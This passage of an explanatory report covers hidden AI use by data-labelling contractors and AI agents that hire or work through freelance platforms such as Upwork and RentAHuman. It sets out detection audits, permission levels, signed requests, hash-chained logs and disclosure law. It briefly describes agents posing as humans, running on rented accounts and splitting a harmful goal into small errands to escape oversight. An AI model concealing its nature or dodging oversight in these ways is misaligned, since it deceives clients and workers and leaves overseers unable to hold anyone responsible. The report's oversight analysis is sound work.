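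An experiment on whether AI helps novices do something dangerous could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose 20% of people complete the task without AI and 35% with it, so AI adds 15 points. If a third of the group without AI secretly uses it and gets the same benefit, that group's success rate rises to 25%, and the measured effect shrinks to 10 points, which makes the AI look safer than it is. Supervising participants for a few hours is easier to justify here than for ordinary training data, because these studies are small and a developer may base a decision about releasing a model on one of them.

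### Test items, records, audits and open labels

Vendors often mix in hidden test items whose answers they already know. These catch people who click at random, but a contractor who copies from a good LLM will pass most of them. Items that models get wrong are more useful for catching this copying. Mercor tells contractors that it wants human reasoning partly because it designs many prompts to deceive even the most advanced models.

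Suppose people get such items right 95% of the time and an LLM 60% of the time, and the vendor flags anyone who gets fewer than nine out of ten right. This rule would flag 95% of contractors who copy every answer from the LLM, but only 47% of those who use it for three tasks in ten. It would also flag 9% of honest people, so a flag alone would not justify dismissing anyone. The items stop working once a new model can solve them, so the vendor has to keep writing new ones.

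Provenance records, which document how each piece of work was made, are better evidence about an individual. For a written example, the record could include drafts, the time of each change and any AI tool the contractor used. Handshake AI's 90-day rule is a basic version of this. Records are much less informative for comparisons, because a person who thinks for four minutes and clicks on A leaves the same trace as one who spends them asking a chatbot on her phone.

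An audit can estimate how much AI is in a whole dataset without accusing anybody. The developer gives a random sample of the same comparisons to people working under supervision, and also runs them through the LLM that contractors are most likely to use. The hidden share is then

(remote preference − supervised preference) ÷ (LLM preference − supervised preference).

With the figures from the worked example, the estimate is (69 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60), or 30%. With 500 supervised labels, chance alone could move it anywhere from about 18% to 39%, which is imprecise but enough to show that something is wrong. At five minutes a label, the sample takes about 42 hours, while supervising 100,000 labels would take more than 8,000. The estimate assumes that supervision doesn't change people's preferences and that the developer has correctly guessed which LLM the workers used. It doesn't work for items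 on which people and the LLM agree, but contamination does little harm there.

Full supervision makes sense for safety reviews and human baselines, where a few hundred independent judgements may be enough. For training data, the cheapest improvement is probably to let contractors use AI openly on some tasks and label the result as AI-assisted. The contractor would record her own choice first, then see the LLM's choice and say whether she had changed her mind. The developer would get both a human label and an AI label, and the cases where they disagree are the ones most worth sending to a second person. A contractor who used AI from the start would also need a way to say so without losing pay, since otherwise she would have a reason to hide it.

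## Oversight of agents that earn money or hire people

Data vendors could let contractors declare their use of AI, and Upwork already does something similar for AI agents. Since August 2026, any user has been able to connect an agent that looks for work or for workers, under terms that appear to make the user responsible for what it does. Other agents work undisclosed through a person's ordinary account, which hides much of what an overseer would need to know.

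### Agents that sell work and agents that buy it

Both sides of the $200 hotel job could use agents. The owner's agent could write the advert, draw up a shortlist and ask for changes, while the developer's agent could find the advert, write the proposal, build the booking page and answer questions about it. An agent has no legal identity, so the contract and payment would still be between the owner and the developer, who may have barely communicated directly.

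Agents can sell work openly. When Upwork tried agents in 2025, they struggled on their own, but its chief executive, Hayden Brown, said that adding a human freelancer raised completion rates by 70% or more (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026, *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers*). Brown gave no starting rate, so the final rate is unknown. Upwork planned to sell such pairs to more clients. A client who knowingly hires a pair isn't buying from an undisclosed AI worker, however much of the job the agent does.

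Brown also said in that March 2026 interview that agents were trying to create accounts and post jobs to hire people, usually because somebody had given them a task they couldn't finish. Brown called it "a small volume" and said the agents weren't very good at it because they didn't understand the work well enough to describe it. Upwork can see its own traffic, so this is credible evidence that agents tried to hire, but Brown gave no count of attempts or hires. Upwork also benefits from the idea that AI creates demand for freelancers.

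### RentAHuman's profiles and its payments

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026 for AI agents to hire people, attracted far more publicity than Upwork's visitors did. On Y Combinator's website, its founder Alexander Liteplo claims 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks. By early December, the site's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertised more than 787,000 profiles but did not list the number of completed or paid tasks.

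The best data come from *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, for which Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded all 303 tasks publicly visible on the site on 20 February. Of these, 204 were posted through the ordinary web page and 99 (33%) through connections meant for software. The share posted by autonomous agents could be higher or lower than 33%, because a person can write a task and send it through a software connection, and an agent can use the web page by operating a browser.

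The site listed 37 of the 303 tasks as completed, but 35 of those had no recorded worker. Whoever posts a task can close it manually, so "completed" may mean only that the poster lost interest. The other two tasks had a recorded worker, but their records don't show that anyone was paid.

Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026) retells a harsher investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit. A researcher who had obtained RentAHuman's internal data found zero bookings on every profile, and more than 400,000 of the 500,000 profiles were duplicates. Three people who had publicly said that a bot hired them had contacted it themselves and made the arrangements on X. Artificial Studio sells AI tools and contrasts its own products with RentAHuman, so its retelling calls for some caution. The zero may also miss some hiring, because the site has separate systems for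 booking a person directly and for posting a task, and the booking counter may not include posted tasks.

Some users had reportedly paid $10 a month for a verification badge advertised as a way to get agents' attention. Two thousand such subscriptions would bring in $20,000 a month even if no jobs were completed. Nobody has established that Liteplo's figure came from these subscriptions, but the possibility makes revenue poor evidence that agents are hiring.

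Individual cases are no more conclusive:

- A WIRED reporter offered himself on the site for two days and earned nothing, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. An agent did offer him $110 to deliver flowers, and sent ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated.
- Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human* names one paid worker, the head of an AI start-up, but questions whether an autonomous agent had set the task.
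- In March a man released a lobster into the sea for a bot's $270 and filmed it. Futurism's *Liberation Day* reports that he complained of not being paid, while the bot's handlers insisted that they had sent the money. People had helped the bot along.

None of these is a verified case of an agent finding, hiring and paying a stranger without human help. The technology doesn't rule out such cases, but a count of profiles can't show whether any exist.

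### Upwork's three levels of action

Upwork has the most developed rules for overseeing such agents. It bans unauthorised automation, and the authorised route is a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI tools to outside services. A small invited group tested the server first, under terms that took effect on 30 June 2026. *Change record CA-C-003368* (2026), a summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, describes three levels of action.

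| Level | What the agent may do | What the user must do |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Search jobs and view profiles | Nothing each time |
| Draft and confirm | Prepare a proposal, message or job post | Confirm before it goes out |
| Binding | Nothing final | Log in to Upwork to agree a contract or move money |

The hotel owner's agent could therefore read 60 proposals while she slept and draft a reply to the best one, but she would have to approve the reply. She would also have to log in herself to hire the developer and put $200 in escrow, where Upwork holds the money until the work is done.

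The third level limits damage the most. The busiest software-connected account in Mehta and Deshkumar's data posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart. At that pace, an agent that misunderstood its instructions would post about 130 tasks in an hour. At RentAHuman's median price of $25 per task, its owner would be committed to paying more than $3,000. If the agent could only draft tasks, the owner would have about 130 unposted drafts and would owe nothing for them.

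How well the second level works depends on the user's attention. The procedure allows a freelancer to spend two minutes reading each of 50 drafted proposals, which takes an hour and 40 minutes, or to click "confirm" every five seconds and finish in about four minutes.

A standard label must disclose when an agent has written a proposal, message, job post or invitation that another user will see, and the user must not remove or obscure the label. The summary doesn't list finished work among the things that need a label. This matters because the agents can now submit completed milestones. A client might see the label on the message "I've finished the booking page" without learning whether a person or an agent built the page.

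Users are responsible for everything a connected agent does, as if they had done it themselves. They can disconnect the agent at any time in their account settings. A second summary of the same terms, ConductAtlas' *Change record CA-C-003369* (2026), adds that users pay fees for an agent's proposals even if they reject the draft. That is doubtful, because Upwork charges users its tokens for sending proposals, and a rejected draft is never sent.

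Upwork's own terms are a better guide on such points than these summaries, and their wording should settle them. ConductAtlas generates at least some of its summaries with an AI model. It has also withdrawn 11 clauses it had published as part of Upwork's main terms, because the quoted text appeared in none of its copies of those terms, according to ConductAtlas' *Upwork Terms of Service*. But both summaries match on the three levels, the label and the user's liability. Version 1.2 of the test terms, from 7 July, mostly added section numbers, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record CA-C-003532* (2026).

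On 10 August, Upwork (2026) opened the server to every client and freelancer at no extra charge. It works with Claude, ChatGPT, the coding tool Cursor and other products that use the protocol. A client quoted in the announcement says he previews and confirms every action that changes anything, which fits the earlier terms. Upwork says every connection runs through an authenticated account, but the announcement doesn't mention the label or the user's liability. The test terms were to last until a user accepted replacements, and ConductAtlas had detected no newer change by its last check on 21 October, so the label requirement probably still applies. Upwork would do well to state this plainly, because clients can't interpret a missing label without knowing who has to use one.

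Fiverr is moving in the same direction as Upwork. By November, Anthropic's *Connectors and plugins* listed a Fiverr connection for Claude with the description "Find and hire freelancers".

### Five things an overseer needs to know

JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) describes an agent that splits one goal into hundreds of small errands and assigns them to different people. If the goal turns out to be harmful, each worker knew only a fragment of it, the platform may have disclaimed responsibility in its terms, and nobody can prosecute the agent.

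The obvious first answer to JURIST's question of whom a victim could point to is the person or company that set the agent to work. Existing law mostly supports this. Nearly every US state has adopted a model law under which software can form a contract for the person using it, even if that person never reviewed the deal. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Harder cases remain, such as when an agent does something its user neither asked for nor could have expected. The user may then have a claim against the developer, but a worker who is owed $25 shouldn't have to wait for them to settle it.

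To hold someone responsible for an agent's actions, an overseer has to know who that person is, which model the agent runs on, what the agent did, where the money went and how to stop the agent. No single organisation knows all five. The table shows what each organisation could usually learn from its ordinary records about an agent that is openly connected to a marketplace.

| | Platform | Payment firm | Model developer | Tax authority |
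|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Account holder | Payer and payee | Its own customer | Person named as earning the income |
| Which model | The connected tool, perhaps not the model version | No | Yes | No |
| What the agent did | Actions on the site | Payments only | Any prompts and replies it keeps | No |
| Where the money went | As far as the payout | As far as the next account | Usually no | Income totals |
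| How to stop it | Disconnect it or suspend the account | Freeze payments | Cut off the model | No quick way |

The developer's column is the least dependable. The developer's customer may be another company that has built a product on the model, in which case the developer may not know the freelancer's name. If the agent uses a freely available model running on the freelancer's own computer, the developer sees nothing.

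If the same agent poses as a person, the platform still has an account holder and a payout, so the first and fourth rows still apply. It loses the second, and the third becomes misleading because the developer appears to have typed every message. The platform can suspend the account but can't disconnect an agent it doesn't know about. The payment firm and the tax authority see no difference, because the agent never appeared in their records.

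A rented account also undermines the first and fourth rows. If the woman in Madrid lets a man in Nairobi run an agent on her account, the platform, the payment firm and the tax office all have her name. EU law requires platforms to report what people earn through them, so the Spanish authorities would learn of her full earnings, including the half she passes on, but would have no record of the man. Payments on RentAHuman can also be hard to trace to a person. heise online's *Rent a human* reports that posters there can pay through the payment company Stripe, with site credit or from a cryptocurrency wallet. A wallet's payments may be public, but its owner's name usually isn't.

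### Identifiers, signed requests and logs

In 2024 a team led by Alan Chan examined three ways to make agents more visible: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier could work like a number plate, accompanying an agent's messages and letting an authorised person look up who runs the agent and which system it uses.

RentAHuman's server gave every poster an identifier whose first letters depended on how they had connected. Posters could choose their own display names, and one account that posted 20 tasks used "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor" at different times. Mehta and Deshkumar could still tell that the tasks came from one account because the identifier stayed the same. But the field for the type of poster was "human" for 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 that had come through software connections, so a worker who relied on that field couldn't tell what kind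 of employer they had.

Some software companies already require agents to identify themselves. Salesforce, which sells business software, requires agents to keep distinct identities when they use its data connections, and forbids developers from hiding which application is calling. Such a rule is easier to enforce where every caller needs a registered application than on a public website that anyone can open in a browser.

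For public websites, engineers have proposed signed requests, which OpenAI has used for its ChatGPT agent since 2025. They work roughly like this:

1. The agent's developer creates two matching keys. It keeps one private and publishes the other at a known web address.
2. When the agent asks a website for a page, the developer's software uses the private key to sign details of the request, such as the site's address and an expiry time.
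3. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature. Someone without the private key can't produce a valid one, and the expiry time limits the reuse of a copy.

A valid signature shows that a request came through a particular system, such as OpenAI's, but not who the user is or whether they approved the action. Upwork's login identifies the account holder but may not reveal much about the model. With both, a platform could answer the first question and most of the second.

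A missing signature proves very little, because the visitor may be a person, an agent from a developer that doesn't sign, or an agent whose operator wants to hide it. A website could refuse all unsigned agents, but it would still have to detect them by mouse movements and typing speeds. Signatures therefore help websites admit honest agents much more than they help exclude dishonest ones. Proof of personhood, which identifies people rather than agents, can show that a person owns the account but not that the person is doing the work.

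Logs help after something has gone wrong. A useful log for the hotel job would record what each user asked for, what the agent drafted, when the user confirmed it and what happened next. If the developer says he never promised free repairs, the log could show that he approved a message containing the promise three seconds after it appeared. He would still be bound by it, but the platform would have evidence that users may press its confirmation button without reading the message.

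The person who keeps a log may have reasons to change it. One remedy is to give each entry a fingerprint that depends on the one before:

fingerprint of entry n = H(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1),

where H is a function that produces a completely different result if its input changes even slightly. If the agent's operator alters entry 40, every later fingerprint changes too. Anyone who kept a copy of the fingerprint of entry 100 can then tell that something earlier is different. This protects entries only after somebody has written them. It doesn't help if the operator left an action out or described it falsely at the time, so a platform should keep its own log of whatever happens on its site.

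Detailed logs are also a privacy risk, because a breach could expose the hotel's guest list, other clients' messages or the developer's bank details. The platform routinely needs to know who holds the account and what the agent does on its site. It seldom needs the full conversation between the developer and his agent, which could stay with him or the company that made the model unless a dispute makes it relevant.

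An agent is easiest to stop where it has the least freedom. On Upwork, the user can disconnect the agent, and it can't have signed a contract before then. But disconnecting it doesn't recall messages it has already sent, and if it has passed part of a job to people elsewhere, someone still has to tell them to stop.

### What disclosure law requires

The EU's AI Act has the broadest disclosure rules, but they are narrower than many people assume. Its Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. It distinguishes between providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them for anything other than a personal, non-professional activity. A freelancer using ChatGPT for a client is a deployer. Three of the article's duties matter here:

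- Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that machines can detect. The duty doesn't cover tools that only help with standard editing. Under a deal that EU lawmakers reached in May 2026, systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply.
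- Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

For most AI work that a freelancer submits, none of these duties requires the freelancer to tell the client. If the developer generates the booking page's code and welcome text with ChatGPT, the marking duty falls on OpenAI. The welcome text isn't news or public debate. The first duty doesn't cover the client either, because she is dealing with the developer, not directly with ChatGPT. The same goes for a survey participant who submits a chatbot's answer and a contractor who lets a chatbot choose between two replies.

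The article would cover a few cases. If the developer adds a realistic AI-generated picture of the hotel's rooms with a sea view they don't have, that probably counts as a deepfake, because it shows an existing place and would look authentic. If an agent answers the owner's messages by itself, its provider should have designed it to tell her that she is dealing with an AI system. Upwork's label serves roughly the same purpose. If the developer reads and approves each message, it is less clear that the owner is interacting with an AI system, so Upwork's rule may go further than the law.

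The AI Act has separate rules for systems that recruit or select workers, including for self-employment. An agent that filters 60 freelancers down to three could count as high-risk, and its user would then have to inform the freelancers. The May 2026 deal postponed those obligations to December 2027.

The United States has no general federal law that requires freelancers to disclose AI work. A California law in force since 2019 makes it illegal to use a bot to mislead people in the state about its artificial identity in order to sell them something. It defines a bot as an account whose actions are all, or nearly all, automated. The law could therefore cover an agent that runs a freelance profile on its own and claims to be human, but it would not cover a freelancer who pastes in a chatbot's work.

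Ordinary contract and fraud law goes further than these AI statutes by covering lies. If the owner asks whether the developer wrote the code himself and he falsely says yes, she may have a claim in many countries, whatever the statutes require. Silence is harder to challenge, and for now the duty to disclose AI work without being asked comes mainly from contracts and platform rules.

### When the label costs the honest user money

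In 13 experiments published in 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people who admitted using AI were trusted less than people who said nothing. People whose AI use was exposed by somebody else were trusted even less. The risk of losing more trust is a reason to be honest only if exposure is likely.

Concealing an agent pays when

money gained by hiding it > chance of being caught × loss if caught.

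Suppose the AI label makes clients offer 10% less, so the developer loses $20 on a $200 job. If Upwork would close his account on discovering a hidden agent, and the account is worth $2,000 in future work, he gains by hiding the agent unless the chance of discovery is above 1% per job. For a newcomer whose account is worth only $200, the threshold is 10%. A harsher penalty would lower these thresholds, but it would also do more harm to anyone wrongly accused.

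Another weakness of Upwork's rule is that the label depends on how a proposal reaches the platform. A proposal drafted by the developer's connected agent carries the label even if he reads it carefully before confirming it. If he asks the same model for the same proposal in a chat window and pastes it in himself, the test terms appear to require no label. Clients who mark down labelled proposals would then penalise people for using the method that gives the platform the best records.

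Clients use messages to judge the person as well as the proposal, and the label helps them decide when to ask for a call. There is still a reasonable case for dropping the label altogether, since every connected agent already has an account holder who answers for it and the client can judge the proposal on its merits.

A better approach is to make the benefits of disclosing an agent outweigh the drawbacks. Upwork has started to do this by making connected agents free and giving users a permitted alternative to tools that could get them suspended. It could also promise not to rank labelled proposals lower in its search results, and a question about AI in the job form could cover agents too. Labelling a proposal would then hurt a freelancer's chances mainly with clients who had a reason to care. Model developers can help too, since some commercial agents already identify themselves as AI or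 decline to take surveys.

None of this would attract someone who runs an agent on a rented account, because they need the client to believe a human is doing the work. The platform still has to rely on identity checks and detection to catch them. The label's more realistic purpose is to move ordinary users into a channel where somebody has accepted responsibility. Upwork could show whether it does this by publishing how many people connect agents and how often clients hire from labelled proposals compared with similar unlabelled ones.
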